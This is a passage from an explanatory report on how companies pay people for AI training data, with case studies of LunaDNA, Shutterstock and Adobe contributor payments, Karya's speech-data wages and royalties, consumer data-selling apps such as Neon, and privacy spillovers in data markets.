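After that, LunaDNA had to send the SEC new financial statements every year. LunaDNA told contributors in a notice that it could not legally complete share sales while the agency reviewed the statements. It set aside any data uploaded in the meantime, so researchers couldn't use it. LunaDNA had also delayed spending on financial reporting during the pandemic, and it did not file its annual report for 2020, LunaDNA's *Form 1-K* (2021), until September 2021. The number of shares that contributors had earned but not received rose from 165,161 at the end of 2020 to 454,258 by November 2021, more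 than the company had ever issued. The pauses probably explain much of the increase.

The original offering could run for only about three years. LunaDNA applied for a new one on 2 December 2021 and amended the application three times before the SEC approved it on 28 September 2022. The old offering had expired by about 1 June 2022, so LunaDNA had no offering in force for almost four months.

LunaDNA put the audit and legal fees for its new share offering at $55,000, about as much as a year's revenue. By September 2022 it had issued 415,904 shares, with a stated value of about $29,000. Paying every shareholder the full listed price in cash would have cost roughly half as much as those fees. Contributors would have received some money but lost their claim on future profits, which was the main attraction of the scheme.

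### Why LunaDNA closed

Barry told Endpoints News that revenue was growing and profitability was coming into view, but that the next funding round was hard to raise during a biotechnology downturn (*LunaDNA, a connector of patients and pharmaceuticals, to shutter*). The accounts partly support this. Revenue nearly quintupled between 2020 and 2021, and the company had always depended on LunaPBC's investors. Exchanging shares for data brings in no cash, and LunaDNA's auditors had warned in 2021 of substantial doubt that it could keep operating.

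The accounts give less support to the claim about profitability, because LunaDNA's annual loss hardly changed as its revenue grew. Barry may have meant LunaPBC, which had its own income and paid the 13 staff. Securities law is unlikely to have been the main cause either, because its costs, though large compared with LunaDNA's revenue, were small compared with the payroll for 13 people.

The database's small size was probably the more basic problem. Management had forecast that the company would earn nothing until it had a million members. If every share earned by November 2021, issued or not, had come from a consumer DNA test, the shares would have represented about 16,500 people, less than 2% of that number. A small database is worth less to researchers, and the prospect of a few dollars in dividends gave people little reason to contribute. The downturn may have determined when the money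 ran out, but a database that small would have struggled to attract investors in a better market too.

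## Shutterstock's and Adobe's payments to photographers

Unlike LunaDNA, which never earned enough to pay a dividend, Shutterstock and Adobe already had paying customers when they began to compensate people for training data, and both have since paid in cash. Each runs a stock-image library that licenses pictures to designers and advertisers and pays the photographer a royalty on each sale. For training data, Shutterstock pays people in proportion to how much of their content is in the datasets it sells, and Adobe bases payments on the number of pictures a person has and their recent sales. Neither company tries to measure what a picture adds to a model.

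### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

In 2021 Shutterstock licensed pictures to OpenAI, which used them to help train its image generator DALL-E 2. Shutterstock seems not to have told the photographers about the deal or offered them a share at the time, according to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*. It had described its dataset business on a help page in July 2021, but it didn't announce the Contributor Fund until October 2022. It made the fund's first payments by the end of that year.

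Contributors together receive 20% of what Shutterstock earns from data licences. Each person's share is proportional to the volume of their content and metadata (such as keywords and descriptions) in the datasets that customers bought. The fund that pays contributors also collects royalties on images that customers make with Shutterstock's own AI generator. Payments are made every three to six months, according to *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*, a help page from TurboSquid, Shutterstock's 3D-model site.

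Every new dataset sale adds to the fund, so contributors can earn from the same picture each time another customer buys a dataset that includes it. Whether they earn more when a customer trains a second model on the same dataset presumably depends on the customer's contract. Since January 2023 contributors have been able to opt out, but only of future datasets.

Shutterstock's accounts give a rough upper limit on the size of the pool. Data licences belong to its Data, Distribution, and Services business, which earned $21.0 million in the first quarter, down 47% on a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026), and $56.1 million in the second (Shutterstock, 2026). If all of this came from data licences, the contributors' 20% would be $15.4 million for the half-year, or 2.5 cents for each of the 615 million images that Shutterstock reported in 2023. The jump between quarters makes it hard for photographers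 to predict their payments.

### Adobe's Firefly bonus

Adobe trained the first commercial version of its image generator, Firefly, on its own library and on openly licensed and out-of-copyright images. The company has paid contributors a bonus every September since 2023, most recently on 17 September 2026.

Adobe has changed its rule for calculating the bonus several times. For the first bonus, Adobe (2023) counted every image it had ever approved from a contributor and the licences those images sold over twelve months, giving more weight to licences. The next year Adobe (2024) counted only images approved in the previous twelve months, plus all approved videos, so a photograph approved in 2020 earned no bonus even if Adobe was still training on it. Since 2025 Adobe has counted content "considered for training" during a twelve-month period, and the licences that content sold. This wording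 doesn't make clear whether an old picture counts again when Adobe trains a new model.

A user on Adobe's forum wrote in the thread *Adobe firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025) that the company had never revealed a precise formula. The FAQ that Adobe updated for the 2026 payment doesn't give a total sum or a percentage of Firefly's revenue. It says that contributors cannot opt out of training and that the company can't share details of future payments. Adobe has paid four bonuses in four years, which is a good sign, but contributors have no right to another because the FAQ leaves the bonus to Adobe's discretion.

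### What a picture earns

The best figures for Shutterstock come from a survey by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, described in PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). He asked 58 other photographers what they had received in May 2023 and divided each payment by the number of images in the photographer's portfolio. The median was 0.69 cents per image, or about $15 for a portfolio of the median size, 2,112 images. Kneschke multiplied the median by the number of images in Shutterstock's library to estimate a total payout of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough, since a few dozen volunteers may not be typical.

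In forum reports of Adobe's 2025 bonus, the highest payment that RedShark News' *Adobe Stock at 10* (2025) found was around $400 for 10,000 photos, or 4 cents each. Many people received far less, and one contributor who replied to Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) had earned $4.88 in all.

In Brutally Honest Microstock's *Microstock hamster wheel* (2026), a Lisbon photographer named Alex reports AI-related income from all agencies of $125 in 2023, $804 in 2024 and $933 in 2025. He has about 45,000 images listed across four agencies, so he earned about 2 cents per listing in 2025, including any income from video.

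The table compares these sums with ordinary sales. The Shutterstock download figure is the company's second-quarter content revenue per paid download, $1.68, multiplied by the royalty rates of 15% to 40% that My Stock Photo reports. The Adobe licence figures come from Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*.

| Payment | Per picture |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock fund, May 2023, survey median | 0.69 cents |
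| Shutterstock fund, May 2023, survey maximum | 3.8 cents |
| Adobe bonus, 2025, highest rate RedShark News found | 4 cents |
| All AI payments to Alex, 2025 | 2 cents |
| One Shutterstock download, 2026 | 25 to 67 cents |
| One Adobe licence, minimum on the largest subscriptions | 33 to 38 cents |
| One Adobe licence on a ten-photo monthly plan | 99 cents |

AI payments add noticeably to what an average picture earns, mainly because an average picture earns so little. Alex expects to sell about 5,200 images in 2026, roughly one for every nine listings. If each sale paid 33 cents, the average listing would earn 4 cents a year from licences, against 2 cents from AI. One download at Shutterstock's lowest royalty is worth about 36 median payments from the fund, or 18 years of payments at two a year, but most pictures don't sell in a given year.

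Alex calls the money "an early redundancy payment". Shutterstock's content revenue was $58.9 million lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At ordinary royalty rates, that drop would cost contributors between $9 million and $24 million. The data pool for the same period was at most $15.4 million. Shutterstock attributes the fall mainly to difficulty winning new customers. Image generators probably explain part of that, but the accounts do not show how much.

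### Why companies count items, and what counting rewards

Both companies already know who uploaded each picture and how to pay them, so they avoid the search for owners that cost about $34 per title in the Anthropic settlement. Without those records, paying less than a cent per picture would be impossible. Shutterstock keeps an internal database of every asset in every dataset, and working out shares takes little more than division. Adobe adds the bonus to each contributor's existing balance and lowers the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for three months, so that people with small bonuses can collect them. But Shutterstock's photographers can't check their shares, because its earnings page does not list which pictures the company sold.

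The weakness of counting shows up in the three-person example. Suppose that A and B supply nearly identical pictures of a famous bridge and C supplies something rarer, with the values from the first section. With one picture each, all three receive 33.3. If B then uploads nine slight variations on the bridge, B holds 10 of the 12 pictures and receives 83.3, leaving 8.3 each for A and C. The model is still worth 100, and the Shapley values are still 30, 30 and 40. (The MIT design for a data marketplace treats copying formally.)

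Shutterstock has welcomed a high volume of submissions, while Adobe has introduced new weekly limits on them (Adobe, 2025). According to Shutterstock's *Content Publishing Standards and Policy Updates*, the company has accepted pictures that fail its technical standards since June 2023, but sells them only to data customers. Shutterstock's fund gives photographers little reason to take more pictures. Alex calculated that he would need to add about 9,600 images a year to keep his licence income steady. At the survey's median rate, those images would together earn about $130 a year from the fund.

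Near-duplicates are easier to make, and both companies reject many of them. Shutterstock's *Why was my content rejected for Similar Content?* rules out flipped, cropped and lightly altered versions, among others. It allows one colour, one black-and-white and one filtered version of the same photo, so a single photo can count three times if a dataset includes them all. Adobe's *Distinct content submission guidelines* lists similarity as one of the top reasons for refusal. One contributor complained in a 2025 forum post, *Rejection of similar content is excessive*, that Adobe had refused 98 of their last 100 AI images for similarity. Both companies say these rules keep search results useful for customers. The rules also protect the pool, but a company that cared only about training data might set different limits.

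AI-generated pictures cost almost nothing to produce, so they are the most tempting way for contributors to raise their count. Shutterstock does not accept them from contributors, arguing that no individual can prove ownership and that it could not ensure that the artists whose work trained the generator had been paid. Adobe accepts them and includes them in the bonus, though its *Distinct generative AI submission best practices* warns against uploading large batches. In the forum thread *bonus* (2025), a contributor who submits only AI images reported receiving $19.01 that year and nothing the year before. Another user cited a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Adobe said AI images made up 5% of Firefly's training data. Shutterstock's position is more consistent with paying for contribution, because Adobe's bonus can go to a person who typed a prompt while the photographers whose work trained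 the generator get nothing for that picture.

Adobe's use of licence counts reduces some of these problems, since a tenth photo of the same bridge adds less to the bonus if nobody buys it. But past sales reflect what designers want, which may differ from what is useful for training a model. Shutterstock can offer AI developers photos it won't offer to designers, which suggests that the two do differ. Counting sales also gives contributors a reason to fake them, and Adobe warns that it may cancel the bonus of anyone who inflates their downloads.

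### The library's share

Shutterstock pays contributors 20% of the revenue from data licences. On ordinary sales it pays them between 15% and 40%, depending on how many licences they sold that year. The smallest sellers get a slightly larger share than usual from data licences, and the largest get half their usual share. Adobe has no comparable figure because it trains Firefly itself, so there is no licence fee to share.

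The first section's method for counting the developer as a participant also works for a library. If buyers could reach the pictures only through Shutterstock, its Shapley value would be half the value of a unique picture and 80% of the value of one that four contributors could supply equally well. By this standard, 20% is too much for photographers of common subjects such as sunsets and too little for photographers of rare ones. Assuming exclusive access favours Shutterstock, though, because many photographers upload to several agencies, and a library that buyers can easily replace has a weaker claim to such a large share.

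Jia and colleagues found that creators elsewhere received much smaller shares. Only 16 of the 73 deals they studied had a public price. Those 16 totalled at least $677.3 million, and they conclude that creators' royalties from that sum "round to almost zero". Only three deals provided for recurring payments. The sample leans towards large, English-language and American deals.

That conclusion is somewhat too bleak, because the table lists Shutterstock's deals as having no revenue share. Four of those deals, with Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, were worth $25 million to $50 million each. At Shutterstock's stated rate, contributors would be owed at least $20 million from the four, or about 3% of the $677.3 million. The table also omits the share that Le Monde's journalists won. Still, 3% is small, and much of the rest went to companies that have announced no revenue-sharing rule.

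### How bundling hides the photographer

Jia and colleagues argue that low payments and missing records reinforce each other. Companies that copy data from its original source often lose details such as the licence and the contributor's consent. Buyers then can't pay royalties, and contributors can't show that a model used their work, which weakens their bargaining position. Contributors who are paid only once also have no financial reason to help keep the records accurate.

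This happens even when the seller keeps good records, as Shutterstock does. A buyer of its datasets receives pictures grouped by theme, with keywords, descriptions and sometimes the age, gender and ethnicity of the people shown. Shutterstock never tells the buyer who took the pictures. Only its internal database links each picture to a photographer, so no one else can work out who should be paid. If the buyer trains a model on the pictures and later trains another on that model's output, the database cannot show which photographs contributed to the second model.

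Photographers and the people they photograph may not want AI companies to have their names, which is a good reason to withhold them. A code number on each picture would protect their privacy and still let a buyer report which pictures it had used. Jia and colleagues propose something similar, a log that tracks data through training and records even small contributions. They acknowledge that the log would need a compact way to represent millions of creators, and that developers may not want to reveal how they filter their data.

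### How the companies defend their payments

Both companies argue that their contributors had already agreed to training. Shutterstock relies on a clause that allows it to develop new products, and Adobe on terms that it says already permitted training. Many contributors accepted these terms before image generators existed. Shutterstock partly makes up for that by offering an opt-out, which Adobe does not.

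Shutterstock also presents the fund as a new source of income and states that it has paid hundreds of thousands of artists. It can fairly claim to do some of the work itself, since its staff assemble each dataset to suit the buyer and its software adds further labels. The portion of the 80% spent on this work is not public.

Adobe (2024) makes the stronger claim that contributors' regular licensing revenue already covers Firefly training and that the bonus is an extra. But the owner of a picture that has never sold has received no licensing revenue for it, and Adobe may still train on it. Adobe has paid contributors much more for a different right. Alex reports that it offered $5 per selected image to include it in a free collection for a year, 125 times the highest bonus rate that RedShark News found. Adobe chose those images individually, so they were probably better than average, and customers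 could download them for free. Contributors could also decline that offer, but they cannot refuse training.

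## Karya's wage and royalty for speech data

Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, India, commissions new data specifically for AI, whereas most photographers in Shutterstock's and Adobe's libraries took their pictures to sell to designers and advertisers. Karya pays people, many of them poor and rural, to record and label speech in Indian languages on their phones, and it promises them royalties if another customer buys the same dataset.

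Karya began in 2017 as a Microsoft Research project in which Manu Chopra and Vivek Seshadri tested whether villagers could do digital work on a smartphone. The two left to run it independently in 2021, with Safiya Husain as the third founder. Customers such as Microsoft and Google need Karya's speech recordings because languages like Kannada, which has about 60 million speakers, have little text or audio online. By July 2026 Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid them $4.42 million in wages.

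### What an hour of reading pays

The simplest task is reading sentences aloud. In Samarthya-Howard's *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (2025), Chopra said it paid a little over ₹450 an hour. In July 2023 the rate was about $5, which TIME described as nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. That implies a minimum of about 25 cents an hour, and many people earn more. A student TIME interviewed made about $4 for a day's labour in the fields, so Karya's rate was closer to ten times his usual hourly pay. Karya's rate is also well above the ₹250 an hour that Business Today's *₹250 an hour to train AI* (2026) reports for Indians who film themselves cooking or sewing to train robots.

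In one Karya project, villagers recorded questions about tuberculosis in ten dialects of Kannada for a health charity's app. Each could complete up to 1,287 tasks, which took about six hours. A teacher named Chandrika earned ₹2,570 ($31), roughly what was left of her monthly teaching pay after bus fares. She expected another 50% once Karya had checked her recordings, for a total of about $47, or less than 4 cents a task.

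Although Karya quotes an hourly rate, it seems to pay by the task, at a price meant to yield that rate. DRK Foundation, one of its funders, says Karya checks each small task and then pays for it. Paying by the task avoids rewarding people for working slowly, as hourly pay does, but a slow reader earns less than $5 an hour.

Karya checks recordings with Microsoft's AI services and employs some workers as validators. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who uses the data, told TIME that the error rate was typically below 1% and attributed this to the wages. She is an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, so she is not a neutral judge. Harder tasks, such as evaluating a chatbot's answers, pay up to 40 times the minimum wage.

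The main limit on what people earn is the amount of work available. The $4.42 million comes to about $22 for each worker who has signed up, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. Because the pay is high, more people want the work than Karya can employ. When it offered an early project to the first hundred people to reply, all of them were men, and most had the same surname. Karya now distributes access codes through local charities and aims for a workforce that is at least 60% women.

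### The royalty and how much Karya has paid

Chopra explained the royalty using the example of a dataset that Google buys for $100. On average, $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft later buys the same dataset for $100, the workers receive the full $100, because the first sale has already covered the costs. The workers share the money in proportion to the hours each put in, according to TIME. A customer that wants a dataset to itself pays about ten times as much, to make up for the lost resales, but Chopra said that few buyers of Indian-language data want this.

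Karya says that workers own their data, though Chopra qualifies this as ownership "in principle". In practice, workers have a claim on resale revenue, while Karya lists and sells the datasets. Karya's website promises workers royalties whenever their data "is used", but Chopra describes a narrower rule, under which a customer who trains ten models on one purchase apparently pays once.

By July 2023 Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to about 30,000 people, or about $27 each. About 4,000 of them (13%) had also received royalties, which totaled $116,000 and averaged $29 each, about as much as the average worker's wages. None of the villagers TIME's reporter interviewed had received a royalty, because they had only just started.

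Karya has not published a newer total for royalties. Its *End of the Year* (2023), *End of the Year Report* (2024) and *End of The Year* (2025) describe the growth in workers and tasks, and the last also gives total wages, but none gives a figure for royalties. Royalties have probably stayed small, since Karya would have good reason to advertise large payments.

Karya gives away some of its largest datasets. Nearly 48,000 people earned wages for contributing to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that researchers and companies can use for free. A free dataset has almost no resale value, so the contributors give up any future royalty. Free access does help people who speak neglected languages, perhaps including the contributors themselves.

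Karya does not seem to have explained publicly how it matches a resale to individual workers. The basic records should be easy to keep, since the app already stores who completed each task and which bank account to pay. Karya also makes the resales itself, so it only has to know who worked on each dataset, not which recordings influenced a model. These records would miss data that changes hands without Karya's knowledge, for example if a customer passes a copy to a partner.

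Paying royalties should also cost little, because Karya already sends small sums to workers' bank accounts. In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff, which helps explain how Karya could pass so much of its revenue to workers. Chopra now says each project breaks even and grants pay for expansion and work that buyers won't pay for. A company without donors would probably have to keep more than a quarter of the price.

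### The case for paying for labour

Advocates of paying for data like other work often call the idea "data as labour". It follows the second standard of fairness in the first section, payment for effort and sacrifice. It also has practical advantages over payment by effect on the model, as in Data Shapley. Karya can count a worker's tasks on the day she does them, but nobody can know what her recordings add to a model until someone has trained it, and measuring that effect takes much more computation.

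A wage is also certain. Chandrika planned to use hers to help repay a loan for her late sister's medical treatment, and a share in a future product would not have covered the next instalment. The customer can better bear the risk that a model fails, because it can spread that risk over many projects and it decides what to build, while the worker controls only how well she reads.

Suppose A and B in the three-person example spend an hour recording their conversation, and C spends an hour reading alone. Paying by the hour gives each a third of the money, the same as an equal split. C has less reason to object than before, because the shared recording took two people's time. If C had needed three hours, C would receive 60 and A and B would receive 20 each, even though the model would be worth no more. When people are paid for their labour, someone therefore has to decide which work is worth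 commissioning, and Karya leaves that to its customers.

The argument for adding a royalty is that a wage is fixed before anyone knows how many customers will buy the data. Another copy costs almost nothing to supply, so without a royalty the seller keeps nearly all the income from later sales, as Chopra says for-profit data companies do. Seshadri goes further in BMZ's *Can data work be fair for all, Mr. Seshadri?*, arguing that data should be treated as an investment, with users paying for as long as it is valuable to them, as with a software subscription. Karya's royalty falls short of that because it depends on the number of buyers, not on how much each one benefits.

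A royalty also weakens the link between pay and effort. Two people may read equally well for six hours, one in Hindi and the other in a tribal language, and perhaps only the Hindi speaker will ever receive a royalty. This seems acceptable when the royalty comes on top of a full wage, because the other speaker has still been paid decently. It would be much harder to defend if Karya cut the wage to pay for the royalty.

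### What a resale adds to a wage

A hypothetical dataset contains 100 hours of Marathi speech, about the size of many in Karya's catalogue. Fifty people each work on it for six hours, or three hours of work for each hour of usable audio. At $5 an hour plus the 50% bonus, each earns $45, so the wage bill is $2,250. If that is 75% of the price, the first customer pays $3,000. The table shows what each worker would earn in several cases.

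| | Total per worker | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Wage and bonus, no resale | $45 | $7.50 |
| With royalties at Karya's 2023 average | $51.50 | $8.60 |
| One resale at full price | $105 | $17.50 |
| Two resales at full price | $165 | $27.50 |
| One exclusive sale at ten times the price | $450 | $75 |

A single resale adds $60, more than the original wage, because workers receive the full resale price. In 2023, royalties averaged only about 14.5% of wages because most datasets had not been resold. That is equivalent to reselling one dataset in nine once at full price. Some of the rest were too new to have been resold, so the proportion may have risen since.

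The calculation for the exclusive sale is based on workers receiving their usual 75%, though Chopra did not say they would. If they did, the buyer would in effect pay the royalty in advance, and the workers would no longer bear the risk that nobody else wants the data. A non-exclusive dataset would need seven resales to pay them as much.

### Expert work at up to $400 an hour

AI laboratories also pay lawyers, scientists and engineers to write and grade training material, at far higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Most of the work comes through brokers such as Mercor.

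Neither PYMNTS nor Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which describes the same market, mentions a royalty. Some private contracts might include one, but recruiters would probably advertise it if it were common. Laboratories presumably keep most of this material to themselves, so there is no resale on which to pay a royalty. Without one, the high rate is all the expert will earn from the work.

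The 80-fold gap between a lawyer's hourly rate and a villager's is hard to justify by effort alone. Some of it reflects years of training, but much of it probably reflects what each person could earn elsewhere. A high hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a steady income. Bianet describes even elite workers as expendable, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the problems of US data workers.

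### What it would cost to pay for all of a model's text

Karya's customers pay for a few hundred hours of speech at a time. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from trillions of words, most of which developers copy from the internet for free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the text used to train 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2,140 per million words.

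Even at these rates, the text would usually cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The training cost covers hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten developers. It exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded total revenue.

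Kandpal and Raffel describe their assumptions as deliberately low, and they are low as a measure of labour. The method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing. But the cost of producing a text is a poor guide to what it is worth to a developer. No developer would spend more than its entire revenue on commissioning a dataset, so one that had to pay would buy less text and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can learn from the same text four times with little loss of quality, which would let a developer buy a quarter of the words.

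The estimate also assigns each model the full cost of its text, although many models learn from the same web pages. If 300 models split the cost of GPT-4's text equally, each model's share would be about what GPT-4 cost to train.

The cost of writing also does not show what price a writer would accept. Most of these people wrote for other reasons and have already done the work, so they may ask for little, or for a lot if they fear that a model will compete with them. Under this method, a 70,000-word novel is worth $150, but HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 each. A 100-word forum comment is worth 21 cents, but people post those for free. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much unpaid work goes into a model than of how much developers owe.

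Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post owes its author nothing, even if the knowledge earns her a promotion. The comparison is weaker for a model that can answer millions of readers who might otherwise have visited the blog. They also acknowledge that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

They suggest a royalty to avoid the upfront cost. Developers would pay writers over time from their revenue, and writers would earn more if a model succeeded, though their total might still be less than the cost of their labour. Individual payments would be small. A dataset that would cost $10 billion at the assumed rates contains about 4.7 trillion words. If its developer paid out $1 billion a year, the author of a 2,000-word blog post would receive 43 cents a year. Finding that author would probably cost far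 more, since most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them.

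## Apps that buy personal data from consumers

Karya pays people to make recordings that would not otherwise exist. Several newer apps buy data that people generate anyway, such as phone calls, shopping histories and social media posts. Sellers do little extra work, so the payment is mostly for lost privacy. The apps differ in how they set the price. Neon posts a rate, Verb lets each user name a price, and pools such as those on Vana and SignSplit offer many people's data together.

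### Neon's posted rate for phone calls

Neon launched in September 2025 and pays users to record the calls they make through its app. According to Gizmodo's *Neon, an App That Pays to Record Your Phone Calls*, it pays 30 cents a minute when both people use Neon and 15 cents when only one does, up to $30 a day. CCStartup reports that users also earn $30 for each new user they refer, with no limit. Neon says it removes identifying details and then sells the recordings to AI companies.

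These rates are not low for speech. In the Marathi example, Karya's workers earned $22.50 for each hour of usable audio. If both Neon users receive 30 cents a minute, an hour of their conversation costs the company $36. But Karya's workers read assigned sentences, while a phone call may reveal the caller's health, debts and quarrels. Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls* reports that Neon's terms also let it use, sell, modify and distribute the recordings in any format, and that lawyers fear fraudsters could use them to impersonate people.

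Neon promised users hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). Earning $1,000 would take about 111 hours of calls to people without the app, or 18 minutes a day for a year. A talkative person could do that, but Neon does not seem to have published its total payouts or what a typical user earned.

Buyers are just as hard to find. Certo Software's *Viral Call Recording App Neon Pulled After Massive Data Breach* noted that Neon had not announced any when it went offline about a week after launch, and it does not seem to have named one since. The first payments therefore probably came from investors' money. The app had more than 75,000 downloads in one day, according to Techlomedia (2025). If 75,000 users had each reached the $30 daily earnings cap once, Neon would have owed $2.25 million, more than the $1.5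 million it raised in its first funding round.

### The security failure and the relaunch

Reporters from the news site TechCrunch tested Neon with a tool that displays the data an app exchanges with its servers. They found that the servers gave any logged-in user other people's transcripts, links to their audio files, both parties' phone numbers, and the time, length and earnings of each call, although the app's screen showed users only their own calls and earnings. Some transcripts seemed to come from people secretly recording conversations in the same room.

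Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, shut down the servers after TechCrunch contacted him. Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered* reported that his email to users promised "extra layers of security" but did not mention the flaw. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) reports that Kiam admitted Neon had never run a simulated attack on its own systems. He brought in outside experts, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, to review the code line by line, and relaunched the app in early November 2025. He said it soon reached third place among free iPhone apps. In March 2026 Neon announced more than $25 million in new equity and credit.

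Kiam credits the recovery to the company's openness with its users, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the email. Some users may have returned without knowing what had leaked. The leak also exposed the phone numbers of people who had only answered a Neon user's call and had never agreed to anything or received any payment.

### Verb and prices set by the seller

Verb, which launched its marketplace on 6 August 2026, asks users to install a tracking app on their phones. Users choose which categories of data to share, such as shopping habits, app usage and social media activity, and which companies may buy the data. They can also set their own price, though Verb suggests one based on how many categories they share, according to The American Bazaar's *Verb launches marketplace letting consumers sell data to AI companies* (2026). Verb expects AI laboratories to be its biggest buyers, but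 neither that report nor International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026) names a buyer or mentions a payout.

Letting sellers name a price suits people who value their privacy highly, because they can ask for more than a posted rate would offer, but buyers may not pay it. In the three-person example, suppose A and B would each sell the shared recording for 5. A buyer needs only one copy, so A and B undercut each other until one sells for about 5 and the other gets nothing. The recording is worth 60, so the buyer gets most of its value. C can ask for almost 40 because nobody else has C's data.

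Few users will know what their data is worth to a laboratory, and many will probably accept Verb's suggested price, which then works much like a posted rate.

### Vana, SignSplit and pooled data

Sellers who act together can avoid undercutting one another. Vana, a company that grew out of MIT, lets users pool their data and vote on which companies get access. Members can refuse a buyer this way, but they still need to attract one. One pool, started in 2024, collects data from Reddit users, but there appears to be no public record of it selling data to an AI developer.

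The Reddit pool also competes with Reddit itself, which licenses its users' posts. A developer that already holds such a licence would gain little from a second copy of the same posts, so the pool would have to offer something more, such as data that Reddit doesn't license or clearer consent.

SignSplit launched in October 2026 with $400 million from W Group, a group of 11 financial technology firms, at a valuation of $1 billion. *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that contributors digitally sign their data to record their consent and the terms of use. They can license it themselves or add it to a pool, which pays according to how often developers use the data. The $400 million came from investors, so it doesn't show that developers are buying.

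Payment by use would amount to an equal split if every record read in training counts as a use, because a developer that trains on a whole pool normally reads every record in it. Payments could differ if they depend on how often developers license each record, but that would not measure what each record added to a model.

### The price of 21 million accounts

A bankruptcy auction offers a rough benchmark for the price of pooled personal data. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it chose a bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, according to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. A judge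 must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

The database covers more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The whole bid divided by 21 million is $1.52 per account, or $1.18 counting only the cash. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s, and excluding them raises the whole bid to about $1.69 per account.

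Even $1.69 is probably too high, because the bid also bought the app, the brand and the AI models, and any accounts outside the US would divide the money among more people. But the business was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the buyer may have bid less than someone else would have paid for the chats alone. Character.AI says it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the platform. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want any buyer to train models on chats only as far as users consented. That condition would make the chats less valuable to an AI developer.

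The price of $1.52 per account is about what Neon pays for ten minutes at its lower rate. The users had no part in the sale and will receive none of the money. Some of their chats concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The price reflects what a buyer expects to earn from the chats, and the harm to a user whose chats leaked could be many times greater.

### Why a willing seller may accept too little

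People who choose to sell their data can also be paid too little to cover the harm they suffer. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors explain why in *Too Much Data* (2022). One person's data reveals things about others, so a buyer may already know most of what there is to know about someone from other people's data. That person then has little privacy left to protect and will accept a low price.

Suppose Ruth and Mina are sisters and a company wants their genetic data. Knowing everything it wants to know about either sister would be worth 10 to the company and would harm her by 12. The sisters are so alike that either one's data also reveals 80% of what the company wants to know about the other. If both sold, the total harm would be 24 and the company would gain only 20, so it would be better if neither sold.

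The company offers Ruth 12, which covers her harm even if Mina refuses, so Ruth sells. Mina then suffers 80% of her harm, or 9.6, whether or not she sells. Selling would add only the remaining 2.4, so she accepts a payment of 2.4.

| | Gain from the data | Payment | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Mina | 0 | 2.4 | −12 | −9.6 |
| Company | 20 | −14.4 | 0 | 5.6 |
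| **Total** | **20** | **0** | **−24** | **−4** |

Both sales are voluntary, yet together they do more harm than good. The company could pay even less, because if each sister expects the other to sell, both will accept 2.4. Opting out, which a 2026 model formalizes, would not protect Mina, because Ruth's data has already exposed her. The payments are fair by Nozick's standard, since everyone agreed to them, but that standard does not easily account for the harm to Mina from a sale she took no part in.

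Acemoglu and his co-authors find that competition between buyers does not solve the problem, and that banning data sales can sometimes make people better off. They propose that a trusted intermediary process the data before buyers see it, removing what it reveals about people who didn't sell. Neon's promise to leave out non-users' voices is a crude version of this, since it would not hide what the user says about the other person. Infopackets also reports that it is unclear whether the app never records the other person's voice or discards it later.

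One reply is that spillovers can help people as well as harm them, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If Ruth's data led to an early diagnosis for Mina, the market might produce too little data, since Ruth would be paid nothing for that benefit. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan offer a different reply in *The Economics of Social Data* (2022). In their model, a middleman chooses to hide people's identities whenever doing so raises the total benefit to everyone. This weakens the case for a ban where buyers want only general patterns, as a developer training a speech model might, but it is less reassuring where companies want to target or assess individuals.

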